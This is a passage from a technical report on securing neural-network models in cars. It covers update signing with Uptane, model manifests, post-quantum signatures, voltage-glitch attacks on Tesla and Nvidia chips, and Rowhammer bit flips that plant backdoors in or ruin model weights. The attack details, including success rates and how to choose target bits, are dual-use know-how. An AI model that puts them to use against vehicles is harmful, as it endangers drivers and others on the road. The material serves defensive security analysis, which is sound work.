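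To deliver a malicious file, an attacker who has stolen a supplier's key must also publish the file in the image repository and get the director to select it. If the manufacturer keeps the image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys offline too, publishing the file becomes harder, but staff then have to renew the signatures made with those keys by hand.

An attacker who steals the key of an external time server can set the car's clock far ahead, so that every list seems to have expired, or hold it back, so that old lists seem current. The stolen key does not allow a rollback, because an ECU will not accept a time earlier than that of its previous update.

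If keys are stolen, the root role revokes them and names new ones. Cars with full verification can receive this change over the air, but Uptane's guide recommends inspecting and updating them by hand because the manufacturer cannot be sure what the attacker has already installed. For a popular car, that could mean a recall as large as Chrysler's in 2015.

### Large files and frequent releases

Uptane works with files of any kind, but some of its assumptions fit neural networks poorly. A network with a billion 8-bit weights takes up a gigabyte. Sending it to a million cars means transferring a petabyte, and a car that keeps its old model as a backup needs two gigabytes of storage. The signatures add almost nothing to this, because they cover a short hash however large the file is.

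Manufacturers can send less data by using delta updates, which contain only the parts of a file that have changed. A small correction to ordinary code produces a small delta, but retraining a whole network usually changes nearly all its weights a little, so the delta may be almost as large as the full file. Engineers can make the delta smaller by retraining only a few layers.

If a carmaker wants to ship a new model every few days, having three people fetch offline keys from three safes becomes tedious. Delegation is a better solution than moving those keys online. The carmaker can give the model team authority over the weights files for one type of computer and nothing else. Uptane also allows a delegation that requires several roles to sign the same file, so the carmaker could require signatures from both the team that trained the model and the team that tested it.

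The release counter complicates the routine task of reverting to an earlier model. If a new model starts braking for shadows, the manufacturer will want to bring back the old one, but cars will reject it because its counter is lower. The manufacturer therefore has to release the old weights again with a higher counter.

### Binding the model to its preprocessing

Suppose engineers train a new network on pixel values between 0 and 1, but the car's old preprocessing code still supplies values between 0 and 255. Both files have valid signatures, and the software may run without an error, but the network's outputs will be worthless. An attacker who has stolen the director's keys could cause this mismatch, as could an attacker inside the car who lets the new weights through but blocks the preprocessing update. A failed installation could also cause it by accident.

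The director has to account for dependencies between files, but Uptane leaves the method to the manufacturer. A car's reports can reveal a bad combination afterwards, perhaps once the car has driven with it.

A model manifest can prevent the mistake. It is a signed list of everything that must be present together, along the lines of the approved list that Oesch and colleagues recommend. For a driving model it might contain:

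- weights: the hash of the exact file that the accelerator loads, after quantization and any conversion for that chip
- preprocessing: the hash of the program, with the picture size, colour order and number range that the network expects
- runtime: the hashes of the software libraries that run the network
- accelerator: its firmware version and settings, such as numerical precision
- hardware: the computers and cameras for which engineers tested the combination
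- tests: hashes of a set of test inputs and the expected outputs

The car can download the whole set into spare storage, check every hash and then switch from the old set to the new one in a single step. If anything is missing, it keeps the old set. Checking the manifest again whenever the model loads would also catch a file that someone has replaced since installation.

A manufacturer with exact lists of libraries can also quickly find out which cars use one that needs a patch. In a separate part of the Gothenburg study, scanning tools found 827 vulnerable libraries in 20 open-source projects related to cars.

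Oesch and colleagues point out two difficulties. Checking the main processor reveals nothing about the accelerator attached to it, so the evidence has to cover both. Some proposed defences also rearrange the weights in memory to hinder anyone measuring the chip's power use. This changes the weights' hash, so the manufacturer would have to approve the original weights together with the program that rearranges them.

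General standards for signing models are still new. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025, along with a specification of the format. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes, signs the list and stores the signed list in a separate file. The signer can use an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore is a service that links a short-lived key to an identity, such as an email address, and records the signature in a public log.

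A supplier could use this format to deliver a model to a carmaker, with the preprocessing and accelerator settings in the same folder. But the format does not require those files, and it has no equivalent of Uptane's director or release counters, so the carmaker would still need something like Uptane to get the right version to each car.

### A malicious model with a valid signature

Uptane cannot protect a car from a harmful model that the manufacturer has approved, whether the training data was poisoned or an employee swapped the file just before signing. The Uptane standard's scope explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build the software.

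Uptane's designers suggest combining it with in-toto, a framework in which each person or machine signs a record of the step it performed. For a model, this would extend provenance records beyond the training data to cover training, quantization and testing, and would reveal a file that someone swapped between two steps.

With ordinary software, a second team can rebuild the program from its source code and compare the hashes. This is much harder with a neural network. Retraining is expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations usually produce slightly different weights, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

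### Test inputs with known answers

Another safeguard is to test the model on inputs for which the manufacturer knows the correct answers. After an update, the car could run the new model on 100 recorded scenes and compare the results with the expected ones before using it to drive. If each scene takes 30 milliseconds, the test lasts three seconds, which is acceptable in a parked car.

The test scenes should be in the camera's raw format so that they also go through preprocessing. The test would then detect a wrong pixel range or a badly configured accelerator, even if every file had the correct hash. The comparison should allow small differences, because two versions of an accelerator may round numbers differently.

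The chance of catching a fault is calculated the same way as in the audit of training frames. A fault that affects 5% of scenes has a 99.4% chance of showing up in 100 random tests, and one that affects 0.01% of scenes has a 1% chance. Testing more ordinary scenes hardly helps against a backdoor, because they do not contain its trigger.

If engineers produce the expected answers by running the released model in the laboratory, a match shows only that the car computes what the laboratory computed, so a backdoored model would still pass. A match with answers from human reviewers, or from a separately trained model, gives some evidence that the model behaves correctly.

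An attacker who knows the test scenes can train a malicious model to do well on them, and malware in the car could return the stored answers. The manufacturer can make both harder by keeping some scenes secret and sending a new selection with each update, but malware that recognises a test can still use the approved model to answer it. Oesch and colleagues also note that monitoring cannot cover untested inputs or guarantee future behaviour.

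The manufacturer can also use the director to release a model gradually. It can send the model to a few hundred cars first, run it there without letting it control anything, and compare its decisions with the old model's. This covers many more scenes than a fixed test, though it will miss a trigger that nobody has yet placed on a road.

### Signatures that must outlast the car

A car sold today could still be on the road in 2046. Updates can add new signature schemes to its update software, but usually not to the first step of secure boot, because the chip holds that code in read-only memory and often stores a hash of the public key in permanent fuses. If someone learns to forge signatures in the scheme used at boot, an update cannot fix that first step.

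Car software commonly relies on RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge. Post-quantum schemes rest on different mathematical problems that researchers believe even such a computer could not solve efficiently. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies backed the US government's call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible.

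On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which both companies plan to adopt for their own systems by mid-2027. Because they named no algorithms, a carmaker cannot tell from the announcement whether the signatures in its boot code are affected.

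The replacements are larger. These are typical sizes in bytes:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (ECDSA P-256) | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44, a general-purpose NIST standard | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| SLH-DSA-128s, based on hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |
| LMS, based on hash functions, up to 1,024 signatures per key | 56 | 1,452 |

Even the largest of these signatures is negligible next to a gigabyte of weights, but its size matters for a small ECU. Many controllers receive data over a classic CAN bus, an internal network whose messages carry at most eight bytes each, so one ML-DSA-44 signature needs at least 303 messages. The nine signatures in a full Uptane check would grow from 576 bytes to about 22 kilobytes.

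Speed is less of a problem. In public benchmarks on the Arm Cortex-M4, a common small processor, one ML-DSA-44 signature check takes roughly 1.5 million cycles, or about 15 milliseconds at 100 megahertz. An optimised elliptic-curve check takes about as long. But the fast ML-DSA implementations need tens of kilobytes of working memory, which some small controllers cannot spare.

LMS suits boot code because the car only has to compute hashes, and many chips already have a dedicated circuit for that. But the signer must never use a one-time key twice, since reuse could let an attacker forge signatures. An offline signing room can track used keys more easily than a busy server can. At one release every two weeks, 1,024 signatures would last about 39 years.

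Manufacturers also have to consider that a new signature scheme may fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK belongs to the same broad family of lattice-based schemes as ML-DSA, although the attack affected no system in use. A carmaker could reduce the risk by requiring two signatures from different families, but this would take more space and make startup slightly slower.

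Uptane lets manufacturers choose their signature schemes, and each public key is labeled with its scheme. Full-verification ECUs can therefore switch schemes over the air once they have the necessary code. The switch has to happen before attackers can forge signatures under the old scheme, because the old root keys must approve the new ones and attackers who could forge that approval could install their own keys.

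For cars already on the road, a post-quantum check in the update software can block forged over-the-air updates. But the boot code will still accept a forged program if an attacker writes it to the car's storage by another route.

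## Encrypted weights and a voltage glitch in Tesla's Autopilot computer

An attacker with physical access to a car's computer can avoid having to forge a signature by making the chip skip the signature check. In December 2023, three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) showed that they could do this to Autopilot, the computer behind Tesla's driver assistance. They used a circuit board from a scrapped car and reported their findings to Tesla, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*. Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data* puts the cost of their tools at about €600.

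That attack targeted the third generation of the hardware. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues attacked Hardware 4, from 2023, the same way and worked out how it protects its neural networks.

### Encryption in Hardware 4

Hardware 4 contains two copies of a Tesla-designed SoC, each with its own memory and storage. On each chip, 20 processor cores run Linux and a three-core accelerator runs the neural networks. Separate cores handle security and safety.

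The security core starts first. Its fixed code reads Tesla's root certificate, which contains the public key that all the others depend on, and compares the certificate's hash with a value stored in the chip. The root key verifies a second certificate, the key in that certificate verifies a third, and the key in the third verifies the first replaceable program. Each program then verifies the next until the safety core and Linux are running.

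A circuit between the processors and the main storage encrypts all data written to it. Each computer derives its storage key from a random number and a secret in its own chip, so moving the storage to another computer does not make it readable.

The weights have their own encryption on top of this:

1. The computer identifies itself to Tesla's servers with a secret called the board key and asks for the weights.
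2. Tesla sends the weights encrypted under a weight key. It also sends the weight key, encrypted for that particular computer and signed.
3. The safety core checks Tesla's signature and decrypts the weight key. The security core encrypts it again with a key belonging to the chip and saves it.
4. To run the network, the computer loads the encrypted weights into secure memory in the accelerator and decrypts them there. The decrypted weights never leave that memory.

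Someone who copies the storage, or takes over Linux while the car is running, should therefore get only encrypted weights.

### How a voltage glitch defeats secure boot

A chip works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltage. A voltage glitch is a very short, deliberate change that takes the voltage outside that range. When the voltage drops, the chip's circuits slow down, and a result may arrive too late for the next step. The processor may then store a wrong value or skip an instruction.

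If the processor skips the instruction to stop after a failed check, it carries on as if the check had passed. In Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*, Werling described an earlier attack on Tesla's infotainment computer: "It has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code."

Secure boot depends on the processor running the checking program as written. A voltage glitch disrupts that execution without breaking the cryptography, so longer keys and post-quantum signatures do not help.

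On Hardware 4, the researchers aimed the glitch at the comparison of the root certificate's hash. When the glitch worked, the chip accepted a certificate they had made. All the later checks then ran normally with the researchers' keys in place of Tesla's, which let them start a recovery version of Linux and log in.

### One success every six seconds

Kühnapfel and colleagues succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206, on the one chip they measured. They made about 33 attempts a second, or roughly one success every six seconds. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding within 19 seconds. Each failure requires only a restart, so a low success rate gives little protection when retries are this fast.

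Preparing the attack takes much longer. The students needed several months to tune their equipment for Hardware 3, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024). Keysight, which sells test equipment, says a professional laboratory could easily repeat the result with commercial tools, and finds it surprising that the chip had no protection against such faults. Hardware 4 added no new protection, and Kühnapfel and colleagues could reuse most of their method.

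Software can also do some of the tuning. In *GlitchLab* (2026), an automated search found a working glitch in every test campaign on three units of the same model.

The attacker here fits profile A3 (device capture). They may be the car's owner or someone who bought a used unit from a scrapyard, and they have as much time as they want. Carmakers can easily underrate such attackers. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines three example methods in the automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434 for rating how feasible an attack is. Two of them rate the feasibility of every attack that needs physical access as "very low", however well the chip resists it.

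The third method depends heavily on what attackers already know. Breier and Hou assume that the first attacker to defeat a boot check with an electromagnetic pulse needs up to six months, while a later attacker who has the published method needs only a week. For someone with unlimited access, the shorter time raises the rating from "very low" to "high" for the same chip.

Other car computers have also been attacked. Pozzobon (2023) used electromagnetic pulses to run unauthorised code on gateway units from Volkswagen and BMW, without modifying the hardware. The TU Berlin team later broke into all three computing subsystems of a connected electric car, as described in *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025). Breier and Hou compared ten published attacks on car parts, including this one. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism,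 and only four attacked a cryptographic computation.

### Which keys the researchers could extract

A glitch that defeats secure boot gives the attacker control of the security core's software and access to everything in that core's ordinary memory. It also exposes the safety core, because the security core controls which software the safety core runs. A key's safety therefore depends on where the chip stores it.

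| Key | Purpose | Where the chip handles it | Could the researchers extract it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board key | identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | security core's memory | yes |
| Weight key | decrypts the weights | safety core's memory | yes |
| Storage key | decrypts the main storage | created in core memory, then kept in a hardware slot | uncertain |
| Chip's root key and the chip's AES and HMAC keys | protect or generate other keys | hardware slots | apparently not |

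The keys that stayed safe went directly into hardware key slots, which are small stores inside the circuit that does the cryptography. As with an HSM, software can use a key in a slot but cannot read it.

The accelerator's secure memory therefore worked as intended, but the design still failed to keep the weights secret. Anyone with the weight key can decrypt the downloaded file on another computer, then copy the model or look for adversarial inputs. A key like this can usually encrypt as well as decrypt, so its holder might also be able to encrypt altered weights. To reject altered weights, the car has to check a signature on the weights themselves.

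Slots prevent an attacker from copying a key but not from using it. While an attacker controls the security core, they can still make the circuit decrypt data with a key they cannot see. They can no longer do this once they lose the computer, whereas a copied key would keep working.

Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using key slots wherever possible. Tesla could move more keys into slots with an update. However, an attacker who controls the first program to run at startup might still be able to run the old code, which generates the keys in ordinary memory, unless the hardware blocks their output there.

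### The Tegra X2 and its test program

Autopilot 2 and 2.5, from 2016 and 2017, used the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip that also appeared in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes Nvidia's hidden test program in this chip. It accepts code over a cable and runs it with the highest privileges, without checking a signature. Nvidia disables the program with permanent fuses before shipping the chip, but a voltage glitch during the fuse check turned it back on.

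The attackers could then read decryption keys that the chip held in hardware registers. During a normal start, software locks these keys so that they can't be read, but the test program started by another route that didn't set the lock. Keeping keys in hardware is therefore reliable only if they are unreadable from the moment the chip powers up.

Many of the secrets in this chip were shared with other chips. The keys for the next start-up program belong to Nvidia, and the same memory appears to hold one key for each manufacturer that buys the chip, up to 63 keys. Breaking into a single development board could therefore expose secrets that protect many other devices.

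Once the researchers had found the right settings, they could repeat the glitch within seconds. They warn that an attacker could hide a small circuit in the device to trigger the glitch each time the device starts. In a driving computer, this could keep altered software running even though the glitch itself changes nothing permanently.

Nvidia reproduced and confirmed the attack. The researchers say that firmware updates cannot easily prevent it. Nvidia told them that all its newer Tegra chips have countermeasures.

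In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, a talk from December 2025, Katze used a glitch only to copy the Tegra X2's fixed start-up code, then searched the code for ordinary programming errors. Katze found one in the USB recovery mode. The exploit requires a USB connection but no glitch, and it works on all Tegra X2 chips, including those in Autopilot 2 and 2.5.

Nvidia cannot fix this error with a software update because the code is part of the silicon, as Red Hot Cyber's *NVIDIA Tegra X2 Vulnerability* (2026) explains. The chip is out of production, but cars that already contain it still have the error.

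### The Jetson flaws

Nvidia also makes Jetson modules, small AI computers for robots, drones and other autonomous machines. Several flaws in their software became public on 31 March 2026. These are ordinary software errors, so an attacker doesn't need a voltage glitch to exploit them.

The US government's National Vulnerability Database describes CVE-2026-24154 as a flaw in a program that runs early in start-up. Someone with physical access can pass the program manipulated instructions, and may then be able to run their own code and read or change data.

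CVE-2026-24148 is an insecure default setting that affects devices with the same machine ID, a number that is supposed to be unique to each device. Devices can end up with identical IDs when a manufacturer copies one disk image onto all of them. According to NVD, an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network to read encrypted data and tamper with data across all the devices that share an ID.

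Users can fix both flaws by installing a software update, as NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) advises. But the first round of fixes was incomplete. In May 2026 the security company ONEKEY found another way into the updated versions, and Kaiser's *Security Advisory* described it in September. Secure boot verified and ran a signed start-up script, but the script trusted an unsigned settings file, so an attacker with physical access to the device could use the script to gain full control.

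The attacker could also obtain the key to the encrypted disk, because the service that supplies it was still running at that point. A third flaw from March, CVE-2026-24153, involved the same service, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson Linux initrd nvluks TApp Not Disabled Info Disclosure* (2026).

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Can an update fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch on Tesla Hardware 4 | the computer and some electronics | no, because the check is in fixed code |
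| Glitch on Tegra X2 | the computer and some electronics | not easily |
| USB recovery flaw in Tegra X2 | access to the USB connection | no |
| CVE-2026-24154 in Jetson | physical access | yes, from versions 35.6.4 and 36.5 |
| CVE-2026-24148 in Jetson | network access | yes, from the same versions |
| ONEKEY's flaw in Jetson | physical access | yes, from 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1 |

When Kaiser published, Nvidia had not yet released a fix for the 38.x versions of the software. Kaiser recommends that owners who cannot update put a password on the start-up menu and, to protect against more capable attackers, also burn their own key into the chip instead of relying on the default one.

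### Countermeasures and their costs

A glitch detector on the chip can detect a disturbance and stop the computer before it acts on a wrong result. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) presents one that compares the chip's clock with a chain of delay circuits. A voltage drop slows the delay circuits so that they no longer match the clock, and the detector raises an alarm within the same clock cycle. It worked on 50 test chips and across the automotive temperature range, from −40 to 125°C.

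Each detector takes up 1,500 square micrometres in an older manufacturing process and uses between 0.2 and 1.12 milliwatts. An electromagnetic pulse may disturb only a small part of a chip, so a designer has to spread several detectors across it. A hundred would occupy only 0.15 square millimetres and use about 0.1 watts at most. But nobody can add them to a finished chip, and *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* cautions that some glitches may cause a fault without setting off a particular detector.

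**Repeated checks.** The start-up code can make the same decision more than once, so that skipping one instruction is not enough. Suppose a glitch defeats one check with probability *p* and the checks fail independently. At *r* attempts a second, the average time to defeat *n* checks is

*T* = 1 / (*r* × *p*ⁿ).

With the values from Hardware 4 (*p* = 1/206, *r* = 33), an attacker needs about six seconds to get past one check, 21 minutes for two and three days for three. Extra checks probably add less time than this, because an attacker who has learned to defeat one check can tune a second glitch for the next. Researchers have already used several glitches in a row against a common microcontroller.

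Repeating a comparison adds a few instructions at start-up and no delay while the car is driving, but the code has to be correct before the chip goes into production. Leaked source code suggests that Nvidia put most of the known software countermeasures into a revised Tegra X1, but the Tegra X2 lacks them.

Many safety-critical chips run the same program on two cores and compare the results, which catches random faults but not always deliberate glitches. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which glitches defeated chips certified to the highest automotive safety level. A single disturbance can probably affect both cores in the same way.

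Nvidia suggested covering the sensitive parts of the circuit board with hard resin or a metal shield. This works with existing chips and costs little, but makes repairs harder. An attacker who needs to open only one computer can still move the chip to their own board.

**Hardware key slots** take up chip area and need a suitable circuit. To protect generated keys as well, the circuit must derive a new key from one slot and place it directly in another. Using a slot adds little delay if the circuit already does the cryptography.

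With per-device keys, an attacker who extracts one car's keys cannot use them on another. The added work is mostly administrative, since the factory has to install millions of separate keys and keep reliable records of them. The manufacturer can still encrypt the gigabyte of weights once, send the same file to every car, and encrypt only the short weight key separately for each computer.

Per-device keys do little to keep the model secret, though. If every car of a type runs the same network, an attacker needs to decrypt it in only one. They are much better at protecting what differs between cars, such as their recordings and their identity on the manufacturer's servers.

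Breier and Hou would give no credit for a countermeasure just because a chip has one. They want test results from hardware representative of production when a successful attack could do serious harm and would either spread to other cars or defeat secure boot.

Several layers of defence can protect a device even when one fails. The TROOPERS conference talk *Happy Little Accidents* describes a glitch that extracted the firmware of a Mercedes-Benz immobiliser, the unit that prevents a car from starting without its key. According to the talk's title, the glitch "almost broke" the device. The immobiliser's defences included a custom chip, scrambled memory and hardware that prevents software from writing new code into memory and then running it.

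### Locked computers and crash investigations

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, published a summary of the 2023 TU Berlin talk. According to the summary, Autopilot's security protects Tesla's models from competitors but also blocks investigators' access to camera recordings that could help explain crashes.

One such recording became important in a Florida court case over a 2019 crash, in which a Tesla with Autopilot engaged killed a young woman and severely injured her boyfriend. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the company said for years that it could not find the record of what the car had detected. In October 2024 a hacker known as greentheonly, working for the victims' side, found it within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's storage. The files also showed that Tesla's servers had received the record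 moments after the crash.

Both sides used the data at the trial. The victims' lawyers argued that the car had detected a pedestrian and failed to warn the driver, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The jury found Tesla 33% liable and responsible for $243 million in damages. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, and the judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce it. Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict or order a new trial.

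The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today, because Tesla has tightened its controls. Kühnapfel and colleagues, whom the same hacker helped with hardware, also expect independent analysis to become harder. They say outsiders need access to the system to study problems such as privacy violations, crashes and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Katze's reason for breaking the Tegra X2 was that a headset maker had switched off the servers its customers needed to activate their headsets.

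But the same access can compromise the privacy of people in the car. Keysight notes that the TU Berlin students recovered video of irregular driving from the Hardware 3 computer. Anyone who buys such a unit from a scrapyard might do the same without the previous owner knowing. Storage encryption that resists a glitch would protect that owner, but investigators would then depend on the manufacturer for the data.

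Separate keys could ease this conflict. Hardware 4 already encrypts its storage and its weights under different keys, so a manufacturer could give an investigator the recordings from one wrecked car without revealing the model. If the storage key is in a slot, nobody can hand it over, and the computer would need a function that exports recordings to an authorised person. The manufacturer would have to build that function in advance and protect it as carefully as secure boot. It would still not help researchers who want to test the network for adversarial weaknesses, because they need the weights.

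## Flipping bits of a model in memory

Secure boot and signature checks verify a model before the car uses it. The accelerator then works from a copy of the weights in working memory, often for hours. An attacker who can run a program on the same computer may be able to change that copy with a technique called Rowhammer, without opening the case or having permission to write to the model's memory.

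### How Rowhammer works

Working memory is usually DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes each row about every 32 to 64 milliseconds. Opening a row also slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a weak cell in a neighbouring row can flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

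Newer memory chips pack their cells more tightly, and their bits flip more easily. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older memory type, to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers have added circuits that detect rows being opened unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers get past these circuits by opening many other rows as decoys.

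The operating system does not detect the attack because it checks only whether a program may access a given address, and the attacking program reads only its own memory. The model file in storage is also unchanged, so hashing it again does not detect the flipped bits. A restart loads clean weights, but the same memory cells remain weak, so malware that survives the restart can flip their bits again.

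### What one flipped bit does to a number

The effect depends on how the model stores its numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit *s*, an 8-bit exponent *e* and a fraction *m*, and its value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*).

For 0.75, *s* is 0, *e* is 126 and *m* is 0.5. In binary, the exponent 126 is 01111110. Flipping its first bit makes it 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷ × 1.5, or about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Flipping the exponent's last bit instead makes it 127, and the number becomes 1.5.

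A quantized 8-bit weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a fixed step size. Flipping its top bit changes it by 128 steps, and flipping any other bit changes it by 64 steps or fewer. If the step is 1/128, the computer stores 0.75 as 96, and flipping the top bit turns it into −32, which represents −0.25. The new value is wrong but no larger than an ordinary weight. Engineers therefore widely regard quantization as a protection against random bit flips.

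### A backdoor from a single bit

An attacker who wants a backdoor has no use for a weight of 10³⁸, since it would ruin the model's answers on every image. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, used the smaller change from 0.75 to 1.5 instead. Their attack, OneFlip, works on 32-bit models and has three steps:

1. The attacker looks in the network's last layer for a weight that one flip would raise above 1 without noticeably affecting accuracy. Most weights in that layer lie between −1 and 1, so the changed weight becomes larger than its neighbours.
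2. The attacker computes a faint image pattern that strongly activates the neuron feeding that weight, for example raising its output from 0.1 to 10. This pattern is the trigger.
3. The attacker flips the bit with Rowhammer. On an image with the trigger, the weight now contributes 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen class, usually enough to make that class win.

One test used a network that sorts German traffic signs into 43 classes. After the flip, the network put 99.35% of images with the trigger in the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.16 percentage points from 90.85%. The attack needs both the flip and the trigger, since the trigger alone succeeded 4.6% of the time and the flip alone 3.3%. A universal adversarial pattern, computed to fool the unaltered network on any sign, succeeded 28.5% of the time.

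The sign network's last layer had 22,016 weights, of which 1,618 were suitable. There were at least 27 for each class, so the attacker could choose any sign as the false answer. Preparing the attack took about two hours on a data-centre GPU.

Li and colleagues flipped bits on two desktop computers and added their triggers to the images digitally. They did not test whether a trigger would work as a sticker filmed by a moving camera. They judge the practical risk to be low, because the attacker needs the exact weights and a program running on the victim's machine. The exact weights may be easier to get for a car, since those from one scrapped unit may match every car of that type.

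Sending the fleet a slightly retrained model does not reliably stop the attack either. After five more passes of training, attacks on the sign network succeeded only about 5% of the time on average, but the best combination of flip and trigger still succeeded 99% of the time.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a quantized model by flipping a single bit. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reports an attack of this kind that succeeded 98.9% of the time on average, with no average loss of accuracy.

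### Graphics memory and error correction

GPUs often use GDDR memory, which is faster than ordinary DRAM but relies on the same kind of cells. Lin and colleagues made the first successful Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000. They could flip only eight bits in the part of the memory they tested. In each of five well-known image networks with 16-bit floating-point weights, flipping the top exponent bit of one weight lowered accuracy by 56% to 80%.

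GPUHammer and other early attacks on graphics memory assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC adds check bits to each group of data. On these cards it appears to add one byte to every 16, so the memory can correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. This takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. ECC stopped these early attacks because they rarely produced two flips in one group.

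A year later, in *GPUThor*, the same group (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented a much stronger attack. It produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of Nvidia workstation card, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some fall close together. In tests with ECC off, the researchers counted 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three.

The researchers then turned ECC on for the one card they could configure. Hammering it caused 94 double errors, about one per hour. Each error shut down every program on the card and required a reset. In a driving computer, such a shutdown could itself be dangerous. Programs also kept running for up to 10 milliseconds before the shutdown and could use the corrupted data.

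One three-bit error had a worse effect because the error-correcting code treated it as a single-bit error, flipped a fourth bit that had been correct, and raised no alarm.

Lin and colleagues altered the tables that determine which memory a program may use, which gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer, even with ECC on. They did not attack a neural network this time, but an attacker with that much control could overwrite a model's weights. Finding usable bit flips took about four days with ECC on, and the final step took less than two minutes.

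According to OSG (2026), a US consortium for research computing, Nvidia now advises customers to combine ECC with a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory the card can reach. Nvidia says this isolation can block or greatly limit the takeover of the host. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, however, the triple error gave them control even with this isolation on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that there is no patch and the researchers consider a complete fix impossible without new hardware.

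The attack produced no flips on several other cards, including newer ones with the same type of memory. Those cards may have better defences, or a different attack pattern may be enough to flip their bits.

### The fragile numbers in a quantized model

Quantization usually leaves a few numbers in high precision. In image networks these are mainly the biases, constants that a layer adds to its results. Software commonly stores each bias as a 32-bit whole number, because rounding it to 8 bits would shift every result in the same direction.

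Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) targeted biases in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. Flipping bit *k* of a bias with step size *s* changes its value by *s* × 2^*k*, where *k* runs from 0 to 31. Biases have smaller steps than weights, but flipping the top bit moves a bias by about two billion steps. A wrong bias also affects its part of the layer on every image.

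In ResNet18, a common image network with 11.2 million parameters, one random bit flip in a high-precision number typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in an 8-bit weight typically had no effect. The 8-bit weights made up 90.3% to 99.8% of the stored bits in the six small image and speech networks tested, so random faults nearly always hit them and usually did no harm. Quantization can therefore protect a model against stray particles and still leave it open to an attacker who targets the high-precision numbers.

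The CoarseHammer attack can use a flip in any bit of these numbers. When every chosen bit flipped as intended, the attack reduced each of the six networks to random guessing within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. ResNet18 typically needed four flips. Storing the weights of two networks in six or four bits instead of eight made little difference because the biases still used 32 bits.

Accepting any bit also makes the attack possible on memory with few weak cells. Suppose that the attacker has searched *m* pages of memory (blocks of 4 kilobytes) and that each cell is weak with probability *p*. The chance that one of these pages has a weak cell at one exact position is about *m* × *p*. A gigabyte contains about 262,000 pages, so with one weak cell in 100 million, the chance is 0.26%. If any of *b* bits on a page will do, the chance becomes

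*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*mb*).

When *b* is 1,130, equivalent to about 35 biases on a page, *P* is 95%. Abumandour and colleagues calculated values of *P* between 95% and 100% for their six networks.

The whole attack also ran on an Intel server with ordinary DDR4 memory, which had far more weak cells, about 37 per million. It took 24 to 32 seconds and crashed the victim's program in fewer than 3% of runs. ResNet18's accuracy typically fell from 95.9% to 10.1%, and the accuracy of a small network that decides whether a picture contains a person fell from 85.4% to 50.2%. Both networks ended up about as accurate as guessing.

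None of these networks drives a car. The attack ruins a model without letting the attacker choose its answers, so it should be easier for a car to detect than a backdoor. The driving computer could run one stored scene with a known answer every second. If each scene took 30 milliseconds, the test would use 3% of the accelerator's time and would probably expose the damage within seconds. Like the tests after an update, it would miss a backdoor.

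### The access each attack needs

All four attacks start with a program running on the victim's computer or graphics card. None of them needs administrator rights or physical access.

| Attack | Where the attacker's program runs | What the attacker must know | Memory attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip | same computer | exact weights, network layout, about 1,000 clean images | DDR3 and DDR4 |
| GPUHammer | same graphics card | how addresses map to memory rows, found by timing | GDDR6, ECC off |
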